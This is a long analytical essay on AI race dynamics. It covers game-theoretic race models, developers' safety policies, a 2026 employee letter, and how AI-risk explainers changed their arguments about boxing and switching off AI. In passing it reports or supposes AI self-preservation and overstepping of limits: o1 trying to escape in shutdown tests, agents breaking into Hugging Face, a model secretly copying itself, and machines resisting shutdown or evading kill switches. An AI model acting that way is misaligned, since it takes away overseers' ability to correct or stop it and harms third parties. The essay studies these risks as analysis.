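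His claim that K3 rivals the closed models overstates its hacking ability. UK AISI and CAISI tested K3 and other models on 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages in Google's Chrome browser. K3 never managed to run its own code on the target, the most serious outcome, while the best closed models did so on an average of 20 of the 41. In a simulated attack on a company, K3 completed an average of 17 of 32 steps, against 28.5 for the best American models, though it finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts. The testers had switched off the closed models' safeguards, so for a criminal, the gap between K3 and the public versions of those models is smaller than the gap in these scores.

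The harness could close some of the gap. Schneier reports that the Czech company Aisle used a smaller, cheaper model to reproduce Mythos's results in finding flaws. AISI says its tests probably underestimate open models slightly, since it made no special effort to get the most out of them. But finding a flaw is only the first stage of an attack, and K3 failed at a later one.

Restrictions can still be useful when the lead over open models is only a few months. Mythos provides a rough test. In mid-October 2026, six months after Anthropic limited access to it, the best open model on Epoch AI's hacking index, GLM-5.3, scored 160, compared with 165 for Mythos. Mantell and Stewart warn that some scores rest on only a few tests, but if these are about right, the restriction kept Mythos's level of hacking ability out of open circulation for at least half a year.

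Defenders can use that time because the flaws they fix stay fixed. Suppose they use a restricted model to find the flaws it could exploit, and each month they fix a fifth of those that remain. About 51% (0.8^3) are left after three months, and about 26% (0.8^6) after six. The rate is invented, but at any similar steady rate, three extra months would let defenders fix a good share of the flaws an attacker could otherwise use.

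The fixes also have to reach users. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe a controlled test in which GLM-5.3 used security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet sent to users. The model identified the flaw behind each fix and built working attacks on six versions of the browser for about $1,000 each. So a head start can briefly backfire if it produces many published fixes that take weeks to reach users.

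Schneier is most persuasive about who gets early access. Hugging Face was under attack and couldn't use the best models, so the months of restriction harmed it. He argues that nobody can enable defence without enabling attack. That is true of a model's abilities, but a developer that keeps the weights can still choose who uses the model. It could give many more defenders access before they need it, without giving access to everyone.

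He is also right that national rules have limited reach. By Raschka's count, the best American open model in early December, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind the closed frontier, about three months further behind than K3.1 Pro. If the United States had barred its own companies from publishing weights, K3.1 Pro would still have been the best open model in the world.

A pause by the leading companies differs from a limit on users because followers may partly depend on leaders. The Decoder suggests that distillation, training a model on a stronger model's output, may explain why K3 trails so far in writing exploits. If so, blocking hacking requests also gives rivals less to copy, and a pause by the leaders would slow their rivals' progress.

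A few months help much less against the danger Alexander had in mind. Software companies know how to fix a flaw once somebody finds it, but nobody yet knows how to make a superintelligence reliably safe, and Alexander expected Dr. Good's testing to take years.

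## How competition changes a developer's choices

In Alexander's story about sharing AI research, Dr. Good keeps testing while Dr. Amoral overtakes him. Dr. Amoral is dangerous, but competing with him doesn't make Dr. Good less careful. A real Dr. Good might see how far the other laboratory had got and cut his own tests short.

Explainers often treat two different problems as one. In a *weakest-link* problem, developers don't respond to each other, and the danger to everyone depends on the least careful one. The twenty-first team in Alexander's FAQ is an example. In a *race*, each developer lowers its own standards because of what its rivals are doing or might do, as Urban's engineers do.

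### Twenty-one teams that ignore each other

The *Superintelligence FAQ* doesn't estimate how likely each of its twenty-one teams is to be careful. Suppose that each has a 0.95 chance, whatever the others do. The chance that all of them are careful is then 0.95^21, or about 0.34, so at least one team is careless roughly two times in three. Making one team perfectly careful raises the chance that all are careful only to 0.36, while reducing the number of teams to five raises it to 0.77. With twenty-one teams, each would need about a 0.998 chance of being careful to bring the overall chance up to 0.95.

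The calculation probably exaggerates the risk, because real developers aren't independent. They hire each other's staff, read the same papers and obey many of the same laws. If they were always either all careful or all careless, the chance that all of them were careful would be 0.95 again. The true figure is between 0.34 and 0.95, and nobody knows where. Shared habits also have a drawback, because developers who rely on the same faulty test will all miss the same fault.

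In a race, rivals can affect how cautious each team is. If fear of rivals lowers each team's chance of being careful from 0.95 to 0.90, the chance that all of them are careful drops from 0.34 to 0.11. A race differs from a weak-link problem in how the other developers would respond if a rival vanished. Racers would slow down, while weak links would carry on as before. Google was plainly reacting to a competitor when it released its chatbot only after ChatGPT had appeared.

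### A race between two teams

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013, usually cited in its 2016 version) presents a small mathematical model of the race. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability, *c*, and chooses a level of safety, *s*, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score builds the AI. The AI works as intended with probability equal to the winner's *s* and otherwise causes a disaster, so the risk depends only on the winner's level of safety.

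A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. At an enmity of 0, a team doesn't mind who wins, while at 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Armstrong and colleagues look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can do better by changing only its own choice. When all the teams know each other's capabilities, the most capable team always wins. Its safety level equals its lead over the second team divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1.

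In a race between two teams with an enmity of 1 and a lead of 0.1, the leader might choose a safety level of 0.5. The other team can then win by going slightly below 0.4, which gives it almost a 40% chance of a success worth 1. If it loses, it gets nothing even if the leader's AI works, so it cuts its precautions. The leader cuts its own to stay ahead, and the teams keep undercutting each other until the leader's safety level is 0.1. At that point the other team could win only by giving up all its precautions, which would make disaster certain, so the leader wins with a 90% chance of disaster.

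A larger lead changes the result, and so does less enmity:

| Lead | Enmity | Winner's safety | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 | 90% |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 80% |
| 0.6 | 1 | 0.6 | 40% |
| 0.6 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% |

Both teams have the same values in every row, and neither is reckless by temperament. The same team that would almost certainly cause a disaster with a rival close behind would be perfectly safe with a long lead and a little goodwill. This partly supports Alexander's hope of putting the best researchers on Dr. Good's team. It also suggests that a careful team does harm by publishing work that lets other teams catch up, even if they are careful too.

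### More teams, more enmity, more information

Because a team doesn't choose the size of its lead, Armstrong and colleagues draw each team's capability at random between 0 and a maximum, *µ*, and calculate the average chance of disaster. When *µ* is large, capability mostly decides who wins and a team gains little by skimping on safety, but when *µ* is small, skimping can easily decide the race.

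In the simplest case, no team knows any team's capability, including its own. If one of *n* teams lowers its safety by a tiny amount, its chance of winning rises by that amount divided by *µ*. Winning rather than losing to a rival is worth *s* times *e*, where *s* is the safety level and *e* is the enmity between teams. But the team would have won anyway with probability 1/*n*, and in those cases lowering safety only adds danger. The gain and the loss balance when *s* = *µ*/(*en*), so more teams and more enmity both reduce safety.

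The paper's formulas give these chances of disaster when *µ* is 1:

| | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | All teams know all capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Five teams, enmity 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

The odd result is that development is safest when teams know neither how strong they are nor how close their rivals are, because they then have less reason to take risks. A team that knows it has a close rival will take risks to beat it, and a team that knows it is weak will take risks to compensate.

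Extra teams don't always raise the risk of disaster. If each team knows only its own capability, the weak ones take the risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against a large field. When *µ* is 4 and enmity is 0.5, the chance of disaster is about 4.7% with two teams and 4.0% with five. But that race is mild, and in harder ones extra teams add to the danger. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues reached a similar conclusion by a different approach in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026). They found that when an industry has a fixed pool of resources, splitting it among more firms shifts those resources towards speed.

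These percentages come from a model with one finish line, one winner and one decision about safety, in which every precaution slows a developer down, so they aren't estimates for real companies. In 2013 Armstrong and colleagues thought that AI researchers were close to the case of complete ignorance, because nobody knew how hard AI was or which approach would work. Companies now publish test scores with their models, and outsiders measure the gaps between companies in days, so the case of public information with a short lead looks more relevant. The match isn't exact, because companies also have unreleased models.

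### When a disaster would ruin everybody

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, change two of these assumptions. In their model, two firms can change speed at any time, and each can see the other's speed. Speed ranges from zero (a pause) to one (full speed), and safety research advances at a steady rate below one. Whenever the more advanced firm's AI is ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits.

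If the risk is low, the firms race. If it is high, racing can't last, because each firm does better by letting safety research catch up. In between, racing and mutual restraint are both stable, so firms in the same situation could end up doing either. This changes the 2013 model's most pessimistic conclusion, that teams with much enmity always cut corners when leads are short. Fudenberg and Koh's firms have no goodwill towards each other, but fear for their profits is enough to restrain them.

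Competing firms will hold back only if they fear a large risk of disaster. Suppose two equal firms can each increase their profits by 20% a year by racing, which carries a fixed yearly risk of disaster. If both instead keep pace with safety research, which moves half as fast, their profits grow by 10% a year and they run no risk. By Fudenberg and Koh's formulas, the firms are better off holding back together only if the risk from racing is above about 10% a year. At 5% a year, both would prefer to race, although the chance of a disaster within ten years would be about 40%. The growth figures are invented, but in general a firm that counts only its own profits will accept far more danger than the public would. Fudenberg and Koh note that restraint would be easier if firms also cared about society's losses.

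Fudenberg and Koh also reach a different conclusion about information. If firms can hide new capabilities for a while before using them, restraint becomes harder to sustain, because a firm can build a larger lead before its rival responds. The teams in the 2013 model choose only once, so learning about a rival can only frighten or reassure them. Fudenberg and Koh's firms can also use the information to check that the other is holding back, and to speed up if it isn't. Companies revise their plans every few months, so the later model is the better guide here. It supports openness about what developers have built, though not necessarily about how they built it.

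In contrast, *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) finds that competition can remove a developer's reason to wait. In standard theory, a firm should delay an investment that it can't reverse and that might go badly wrong. In this paper's model, however, a catastrophe would hit every competitor. A developer that expects a rival to build the machine anyway therefore faces the same risk of catastrophe whether it moves first or waits, and may as well try to win. The two models differ on whether one developer's restraint lowers the total risk. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a leader that pauses stops the danger from growing, which gives its rival a reason to wait too. A pause achieves very little if a careless rival is a week behind and will never wait.

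The choice also depends heavily on how much better it is to win than to lose. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) examines when self-interest might lead two countries to hold back from building superintelligence. A country gets 1 if it wins safely and 1 − *W* if it loses safely, where *W* is the winner's advantage. The paper assumes a safety level of 0.85 for a country that races. Suppose a disaster is worth 0. Two evenly matched countries that both hold back can each expect 1 − *W*/2. A country that races alone can expect at most 0.85, even if racing guarantees a win. Holding back is therefore better whenever *W* is below 0.3, provided the other country does the same. This argument for restraint doesn't work for someone who thinks the winner will rule the world, because they should set *W* close to 1.

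People may not follow any of these formulas. In an experiment reported in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants raced an opponent and chose between safe and unsafe development. They considered the opponent's earlier choices, and those who had fallen behind chose the unsafe option more often. Their general willingness to take risks did not alone explain the results. A laboratory game is very different from a company board's decisions, but the experiment supports the idea that a developer's position in the race affects how careful it is.

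### Safety policies that mention rivals

Companies seldom announce that they will be less careful if a competitor is, but OpenAI and Anthropic have come fairly close to saying so in documents explaining how they would prevent disasters.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out the safeguards that the company requires before it releases a model capable of severe harm, defined as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. If a rival released such a model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI could adjust its own requirements for that kind of danger. It would first have to confirm rigorously that the release had happened, judge that the change wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, and tell the public. It would also have to remain more protective than the rival and share information to support that claim.

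The idea behind this is sensible, because a company prevents less harm by refusing to help with a biological weapon if anybody can already get that help from another company's model. But refusing probably still prevents some harm, since a second source would make the help easier to find and would remain available if the first company repaired or withdrew its model. OpenAI's condition about overall risk should rule out such cases, although OpenAI would decide whether the condition was met.

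The clause also connects the two problems that explainers merge. Alexander's twenty careful teams don't change their behaviour when the twenty-first turns out to be careless. If all twenty had a clause like OpenAI's, the careless team's release could give each of them a reason to relax its safeguards. They could do this only after someone else released a poorly protected model, and they would have to keep their safeguards stronger than the careless team's. If the released model were open-weight, nobody could recall it, so the reason for relaxing would be permanent.

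Until February 2026, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* committed the company to reducing the risk from its own models to acceptable levels whatever other developers did. According to Semafor, the old policy required Anthropic to stop training past a certain threshold unless it could be certain that the AI would be safe. Anthropic dropped that pledge when it replaced the policy. In the 2026 version, it separates what it plans to do regardless of others from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and says it "cannot commit to following" the industry-wide recommendations "unilaterally".

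Anthropic explains the change as a collective action problem, in which parties acting separately produce a result that none of them wants. Anthropic says that if one developer paused while others continued with weak protections, the least careful would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME, in a remark quoted by PC Gamer, that it made little sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

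Anthropic argues that if a careful developer paused, the least careful ones would set the pace. This is an argument for behaving like a racer. It could be right, and a careful developer that drops out does leave the field to others. But the company also writes that this situation "has not yet arisen". It loosened its promise because of competition it expected, before any rival had forced it to choose between pausing and falling behind.

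*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, points out that Anthropic did not lower any of its existing protections. Anthropic turned a demanding standard for guarding model weights against theft into a recommendation to the industry, and it added regular risk reports and a list of public safety goals. GovAI's initial reaction was still rather negative. A promise to pause matters most when it is hard to keep, so it is only partly reassuring that no protections were lost immediately.

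An appendix describes what Anthropic will do in three situations. If Anthropic has a very capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay until it can make a strong case that the risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If all competitors with such models have strong protections, Anthropic will match or exceed them, delaying if necessary until it can. If one competitor has a better protection that Anthropic could copy at a similar cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to copy it but won't necessarily delay.

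The appendix contains no firm commitment for a close race against a careless competitor. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing in cases the appendix doesn't cover, which leaves the decision open in the case that is most dangerous in the 2013 model. The promise to delay while ahead resembles that model's result for a team with a long lead, but it depends on Anthropic knowing how far ahead it is. Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in. Fudenberg and Koh describe this difficulty with hidden capabilities.

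The two policies are strong evidence that rivals' behaviour affects how developers plan, because a company gains little credit by admitting it. They are weaker evidence about what developers do, since they leave room for less caution in future but don't record any company removing a safeguard because of a rival.

### What employees asked for in July 2026

On July 28, 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, employees of several frontier developers published an open letter titled "Pacing the Frontier". They wrote that AI companies might be close to automating AI research, and that progress could then outrun people's ability to understand or control the results. They added that each company and country was "under intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow that acceleration". They asked the US government to support an international effort to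 develop the technical and governance tools for deliberately setting the pace.

The letter, which Mowshowitz reprinted in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, did not ask anyone to slow down yet, so people who thought a slowdown would be premature could still sign it. That helps explain the broad support that Nolan (2026) describes in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. The signers included senior executives such as Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who later published essays about pacing. OpenAI and Anthropic also endorsed the letter as companies.

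By the first evening, 9.8% of Anthropic's staff had signed, compared with 3.3% at OpenAI and 1.9% at Google and DeepMind, according to one count based on employee numbers from LinkedIn. Many employees had had only a few hours to sign. Mowshowitz noted that xAI, Elon Musk's AI company and by then part of SpaceX, was conspicuously missing. An agreement to slow down would be fragile if one capable developer stayed out.

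Several signers of the letter described the race. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI said that by default, competition rewards whoever will move fastest and accept the most risk. Leo Gao, also of OpenAI, wrote that no individual developer was willing to stop alone, so they would have to coordinate. These signers see the decisions from inside and were publicly criticising the conditions under which their own employers work, so their testimony is strong evidence that the pressure exists. But the letter doesn't name a precaution that any company gave up, and a developer in a hurry may blame its rivals because it is convenient.

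Altman, who had long favoured rapid progress, also moved towards the signers' position. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) quotes him saying that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development" so that society has time to prepare. OpenAI had already shown that one company could stop some of its work without waiting for an agreement when it paused training after the break-in, although the break-in was an accident it could hardly ignore.

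### Whether developers have to race

In a prisoner's dilemma between two developers, each does better by racing, whatever the other does, but both would be better off if neither raced. Suppose each developer gets a payoff of 3 if both are careful and 2 if both race. If only one races, it gets 4 and the careful one gets 1. Racing therefore gets a developer 4 instead of 3 if its rival is careful, and 2 instead of 1 if its rival races.

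*Against racing to AGI* (2025) disputes that this game describes AI. It argues that racing brings extra dangers, which fall on the racer too, and that people may overestimate what the winner gains. Racing also makes opponents more likely to race. If the first two points lower the value of racing alone from 4 to 2.5, a developer should still race against a racer, but its best reply to a careful rival is now to be careful, since they each get 3 when both are careful.

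The outcome then depends on what each developer believes about the other. With these payoffs, a developer should be careful if it thinks its rival is more than two-thirds likely to be careful, so it holds back at 70% and races at 60%. A rumour that the rival is racing could lower its estimate that much, and the developer would then be racing too. A writer who tells developers that all their competitors are certain to race may therefore help start the race that the warning is meant to prevent.

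Agreements could correct such beliefs, especially if developers could check each other's work. But competitors who agree to limit what they produce look much like a cartel. Felstead (2025) warns in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* that fear of US antitrust law may deter companies even from useful cooperation, such as joint safety tests and shared information. Geoff Penington of OpenAI raised the same worry when signing the July letter. The worry has some basis, since critics of a government-backed slowdown think it would mainly protect the leading companies. Joint testing should be easier to defend than an agreement about when to release products.

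Developers can also copy each other's precautions without any agreement. OpenAI notes that its reports on capabilities and safeguards parallel Anthropic's, and that Meta's policy helped shape OpenAI's criteria for choosing which dangers to track. Anthropic has promised to adopt a competitor's better protections, but only when the cost is similar to what the competitor paid. So far, this kind of imitation seems most likely for measures that cost little, such as reports and procedures.

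Customers reward some kinds of caution too. A bank doesn't want a programming agent that deletes its records, so a developer that prevents this will sell more. In such cases safety is part of the product, and subtracting it from a team's score, as the 2013 model does, is a mistake. Mowshowitz thinks developers spend less on safety than their own interests justify, and that spending more would increase their sales. If he is right, part of the problem is that developers misjudge the market. But customers have much less reason to pay for precautions that protect third parties, such as Hugging Face, which was not OpenAI's customer for the tests that led to the break-in.

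Courts can make developers pay for harm to strangers, but only up to what the developer is worth. Suppose a company worth $1 trillion has a 1% chance of causing $10 trillion in damage. The expected damage is $100 billion, but the company's own expected loss is only $10 billion. A $20 billion precaution that removed the danger would therefore be worth buying for society but not for the company's shareholders. Liability works better for ordinary accidents than for the catastrophes described in AI risk explainers.

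Rules that apply before any harm occurs don't have this limit. OpenAI has published a separate framework showing how its practices meet legal requirements in California and the European Union, and Anthropic thinks third-party oversight of all relevant developers is probably the best way to implement its industry-wide recommendations. A developer loses less by being careful if its competitors have to be careful too. This works only among developers the rules cover, which is why Anthropic wants countries to harmonise their rules.

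## How explainers rewrote their answers

Muehlhauser wrote only two sentences about competitive pressure in his 2013 FAQ. Ten years later, writers were telling newcomers that competition was one of the main reasons to worry about AI. Much of the change happened between March and June 2023, when ChatGPT was a few months old and anyone could see how companies treated their most capable systems.

### Four rules already broken

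The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter dated March 22, 2023, asked every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The signers wrote that advanced AI called for careful planning, that this was "not happening", and that laboratories were in an "out-of-control race" to build machines nobody could understand or reliably control. OpenAI had suggested that the most advanced developers might at some point need to limit how fast they increased the computing power behind new models, and the signers replied that this point had come. They wanted a pause that outsiders could verify and that included all the key developers, imposed by governments if the developers didn't agree quickly.

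More than 30,000 people signed, including Musk and Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak, but the pause never happened. Tegmark, who organised the letter, told The Guardian (2023) six months later that he hadn't expected it to stop the companies, and that executives were locked in a "race to the bottom". He may be right about the race, but the letter's failure is weak evidence for it, because an executive who wanted to pause but couldn't do it alone would have carried on, and so would one who thought the letter was nonsense.

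In an April essay for TIME, *The 'Don't Look Up' Thinking That Could Doom Us With AI*, Tegmark (2023) compared the public's response to AI with a film in which people ignore an approaching comet. He summed up past advice about powerful AI in four rules: don't teach it to code, because that helps it improve itself; don't connect it to the internet, where it could learn to manipulate people or gain power; don't give it a public API, because people with bad intentions could build it into their own programs; and don't start an arms race, because everyone will put speed before safety. He wrote that the industry had broken all four and had proved that it couldn't regulate itself. He thought the companies' leaders meant well but that "no player can pause alone".

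Tegmark remembers the past advice as slightly simpler than it was. The Omegas, his own model of a careful developer, kept Prometheus offline and away from the public, but they valued its programming ability most and taught it from a copy of much of the web. A single company could also follow the other three rules by itself, as the early explainers had imagined, but not the rule about arms races, because it can't call off a race alone.

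In June, *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) gave competition its own chapter. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, of the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, wrote the paper for a general audience. They sort the risks by cause into malicious use, an AI race, accidents inside organisations, and rogue AIs that people can't control. Muehlhauser had mentioned competition as one way people might lose control of a machine. In the overview, competition can end badly even if no machine resists human control. Companies automate more and more work because their rivals do, armies hand decisions to software because other armies have, and people end up depending on systems they no longer know how to replace.

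Hendrycks and colleagues also kept the careless twenty-first team, but in the chapter on malicious use rather than the one on racing. They write that when many groups have a dangerous technology, the least cautious one may decide the outcome for everyone. Their example is a research team that publishes a biology model in the hope of saving lives. The chapter on organisations covers accidents that can happen without a rival, such as Chernobyl.

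### From the robot to its owner

Writers changed their answer about the off switch even more than their answer about the box. In the 2016 *Superintelligence FAQ*, Alexander had an imagined reader ask whether people could turn off a superintelligence once it started trying to take over the world. His answer begins with "No". He argues that a machine built to calculate as many digits of pi as possible will calculate none once it is off, so it will try hard to stop anyone from switching it off.

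In a June 2023 episode of the Clearer Thinking podcast, *Will AI destroy civilization in the near future?*, Connor Leahy, who runs the AI safety company Conjecture, gave both an old and a new answer. In his "old school" answer, a robot told to fetch coffee as fast as possible breaks through a wall and runs over the cats. When its owner reaches for the off button, the robot blocks the way, because it can't fetch coffee while it is off. His "new school" answer leaves out the robot's resistance because he didn't expect people to try turning AI off: "people won't do that". He said that companies' share prices depended on putting AI into wide use, and that companies were building it into infrastructure while hobbyists ran open models at home.

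He treated the idea of keeping an AI in a box the same way. People used to tell him that nobody would be silly enough to connect an AI to the internet, and he now pointed them to ChatGPT's plugins and AutoGPT. When he tried an early version of AutoGPT, its example goal was to make as much money as possible. The host, Spencer Greenberg, added that the problem would remain if 90% of companies had an off button and 10% didn't, which is Alexander's point about the twenty-first team.

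Leahy overstated his case when he said that there would be no shut-off button. The open models could not be shut down centrally, but OpenAI could have shut ChatGPT down that afternoon. His evidence was about developers' reluctance to shut a model down. A company that makes its money from a product will want to be very sure before turning it off.

*Would We Really Shut Down A Misbehaving AI?* describes how that reluctance works even when nobody is greedy or racing. Managers once left a rocket outdoors as bad weather approached because moving it inside meant a long delay. They kept persuading themselves that the forecast was acceptable until it was too late to move the rocket. Shutting down an AI could also take more than pressing one button. An engineer who discovered that GPT-4 was secretly preparing to copy itself would have to stop ChatGPT and several separate services for business customers,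 across multiple data centres.

Hendrycks and colleagues answer the same question in an appendix. They start with speed, since a catastrophe might unfold before anyone could react, and then turn to dependence on AIs that might be running energy grids. Next they cite people who would fight a shutdown, as people have kept illegal websites and Bitcoin going, and people who think that AIs have rights. They mention that an AI might try to preserve itself, which had been Alexander's whole answer, only after these other reasons. The physicist Anthony Aguirre follows a similar order in *Couldn’t we just turn AGI off*. He first compares future AI with social media and the internet, which nobody can turn off now, and then explains why a machine would resist.

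The comparison with Bitcoin works well for open-weight models, which also run on many people's computers with nobody in charge. It works less well for a company's best model, which runs in a limited number of data centres, but somebody still has to decide to unplug it. In *Can't we just unplug it?*, Oliver Sourbut asks who "we" are and how we would agree to unplug anything.

Explainers returned to the argument that the machine itself would resist being switched off once researchers had test results to report. *Could we switch off a dangerous AI?* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2024) describes tests in which OpenAI's model o1 tried to escape when faced with what it took to be imminent shutdown. It did so in a small share of cases, after testers had strongly prompted it to pursue its goal at all costs. Hastings-Woodhouse replies that some users will inevitably prompt models in that way, so she supports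 her claim about the machine with a claim about how people will behave. She also worries that a model able to evade shutdown would make safety policies useless, including Anthropic's promise to halt training if it couldn't meet its own standards. Anthropic itself dropped that promise 14 months later.

By September 2026, reporters were explaining the off switch as an engineering project. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) reports that there is no red button or single plug, because strong AI systems run across many computers. Companies are instead building layers of defences to detect suspicious behaviour, stop AI agents and cut off their computing resources. Researchers don't yet know whether this would stop a system designed to evade it.

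Meanwhile, some writers began to use "off switch" to mean a way to stop AI development rather than a single system. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that switching off one AI doesn't switch off AI development, and propose an international off switch to do so. Malo Bourgon of MIRI, in testimony to Canada's parliament published on openparliament.ca, describes an off switch as the technical, institutional and legal capability to stop pushing the frontier, and says that building one wouldn't mean using it.

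### What writers dropped and what they kept

| Question | Earlier answer | Source | Later answer | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Why not keep it in a box? | It would get out, or be useless | MIRI's FAQ, 2013; *Superintelligence FAQ*, 2016 | Developers won't use a box | Clearer Thinking, June 2023; *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, 2025 |
| Why not switch it off? | It would stop people from doing so | *Superintelligence FAQ*, 2016 | People would be too slow, too dependent or unwilling | Clearer Thinking and Hendrycks and colleagues, June 2023 |
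| Wouldn't developers be careful? | Suppose they are; another team won't be | *Superintelligence FAQ*, 2016 | They are racing, and have already ignored the old advice | Future of Life Institute, March 2023; Tegmark, April 2023 |

In later answers, explainers dropped the careful developer and most of the exotic tricks, such as hypnotic noises and radio signals made from electrons. In the "They won't" half of their answer on boxing, Yudkowsky and Soares describe ordinary business decisions. Companies train models on computers connected to the internet and let the models run code, within limits that regularly fail. Smaller firms connect each new model to every tool they can find. An assistant that reads people's email makes more money than one that doesn't, and it soon has far more conversations than anyone could monitor.

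The supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* moves Yudkowsky's success at role-playing an AI to a footnote. He and Soares say people often misunderstood their old argument as being about a machine that talks its way past a guard. They think a smart enough machine probably could do that, but their main point was that any useful output is a way to influence the world. The supplement keeps that point, as well as the reckless competitor who ends up in control of the future if a more careful company constrains its own AI too tightly.

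The later answer, "they won't," makes the case much easier to explain to a newcomer. To accept the old answer on boxing, readers had to believe a claim about how persuasive a machine that didn't exist could be. They can check the later answer by opening ChatGPT and asking it to search the web. But that answer is too sweeping, because it describes how companies treat their products better than how they treat their tests. Technology firms have kept the environments where they test risky software off the internet for a generation, according to Insurance Journal's *AI Firms Debate Putting Cyber Tests Online After Model Hacks* (2026).

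The proposed remedies changed too. Alexander ended with four research problems, whereas Hendrycks and colleagues ask for safety regulation, legal liability, outside audits, international coordination and public control of general-purpose AI. They think this is practical because few organisations can afford enough chips to train a frontier model, and governments could track the chips much as they track uranium. One would expect such proposals from writers who had stopped counting on developers to be careful. But the success of ChatGPT had also made politicians more willing to listen, which might have drawn the same writers towards legislation anyway.

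### Why developers cut corners

Pinker had argued that engineers clever enough to build an all-powerful machine would be too competent to leave it untested. Yudkowsky and Soares answer a similar argument in another part of the supplement, *Won’t the most reckless companies naturally be the most incompetent*. Volkswagen cheated on emissions tests for years. Boeing managers knew about flaws in the 737 MAX's flight control system and played them down, and two crashes killed 346 people. Both are still among the largest companies in very competitive industries. These examples show that a reckless company can also be capable, but not that recklessness usually helps a company succeed. Pinker could fairly answer that nearly every airliner lands safely.

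Yudkowsky and Soares don't think competition is the main reason people build dangerous AI. In *Making Sense of the Death Race* they consider the cynical explanation, in which engineers assume somebody else will destroy the world anyway, so they may as well get rich first. They find some truth in it. Musk, who had signed the pause letter, said in 2025 that AI was coming whatever he did, and that he would rather be "a participant" than a spectator. But they think this sort of explanation portrays people as more calculating than they are.

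Yudkowsky and Soares put more weight on self-deception and habit. Scientists have often convinced themselves that something dangerous was safe, and some have died of it. People who work on AI also get used to risks that would horrify other engineers. Bridge builders aim for less than a 1 in 100,000 chance of serious structural failure over fifty years. Amodei has put the chance of AI going catastrophically wrong for civilisation at 10 to 25%, and even 10% is 10,000 times the bridge builders' limit. Yudkowsky and Soares suspect that many executives who quote such figures don't feel that the danger is real. They also think the field selected for optimists, because people who were seriously alarmed in 2015 did not found OpenAI.

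Much of this is guesswork about other people's minds, as they partly admit. It is also hard to refute, since they treat an executive who denies the danger as deluded and one who admits it as not really believing it. But the disagreement over motives has practical consequences. If developers are racing reluctantly, an agreement they can verify would let them slow down, which is what the signers of the pause letter wanted. If developers misjudge the danger, an agreement won't correct that, and somebody else has to set the standard.

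Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that even an international body would be cautious enough. *Why not use international cooperation to build AI safely* imagines one research institute with a worldwide monopoly on building advanced AI. They expect its officials to approve a dangerous project eventually, because repeated refusals are embarrassing. The Chernobyl operators ran their fatal test after three earlier attempts, and NASA launched the space shuttle *Challenger* after three delays in quick succession. "Three delays seems to be the human limit", they conclude, half-jokingly. They say they are less confident in their claims about institutions than in those about machines, and they should be, because it is easy to overlook tests that officials postponed four times and then cancelled.

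Bengio's answers rely less on a single motive. His *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks*, written around 2023, addresses LeCun's remark that people who realise something isn't safe just don't build it. Bengio replies that people may be greedy, malicious or badly mistaken, or may not realise that it is unsafe. His example of a risk taken knowingly is the first atomic bomb test in 1945, which went ahead although scientists had worried that it might ignite the atmosphere. He says that cutting AI off from the internet might help, but that companies profit from wide use and "the ship has sailed".

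He also turns the argument into a small formula. *A* is the chance that, within ten years, people will know how to build a superhuman AI that a midsize company can afford. If they do, *B* is the chance that someone deliberately tells one to do something catastrophic, *C* is the chance that someone's instructions make one autonomous and dangerously misaligned, and *D* is the chance that existing defences protect everyone anyway. All four assume that governments make no relevant changes. The risk is then

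*A* × [1 − (1 − *B*)(1 − *C*)] × (1 − *D*).

Bengio leaves readers to choose their own numbers. With *A* at 0.5, *B* at 0.2, *C* at 0.5 and *D* at 0.8, the risk is 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.2, or 6%. If *B* and *C* are ten times smaller, it drops to about 0.7%. *B* and *C* both depend on what someone tells a machine to do. The formula has no term for whether an AI could talk its way past a guard.

Bengio adds that giving a thousandth as many people access would cut the risk almost a thousandfold. That is right if each person is very unlikely to cause a disaster. Suppose a million people have access and each has a one in a million chance of causing a disaster. The chance that at least one does is about 63%, and with a thousand people it is 0.1%. But if each person's chance is one in ten thousand, disaster is practically certain with a million people and still about 10% likely with a thousand. Restricting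 access helps in both cases, but in the second it leaves a risk that nobody should accept.

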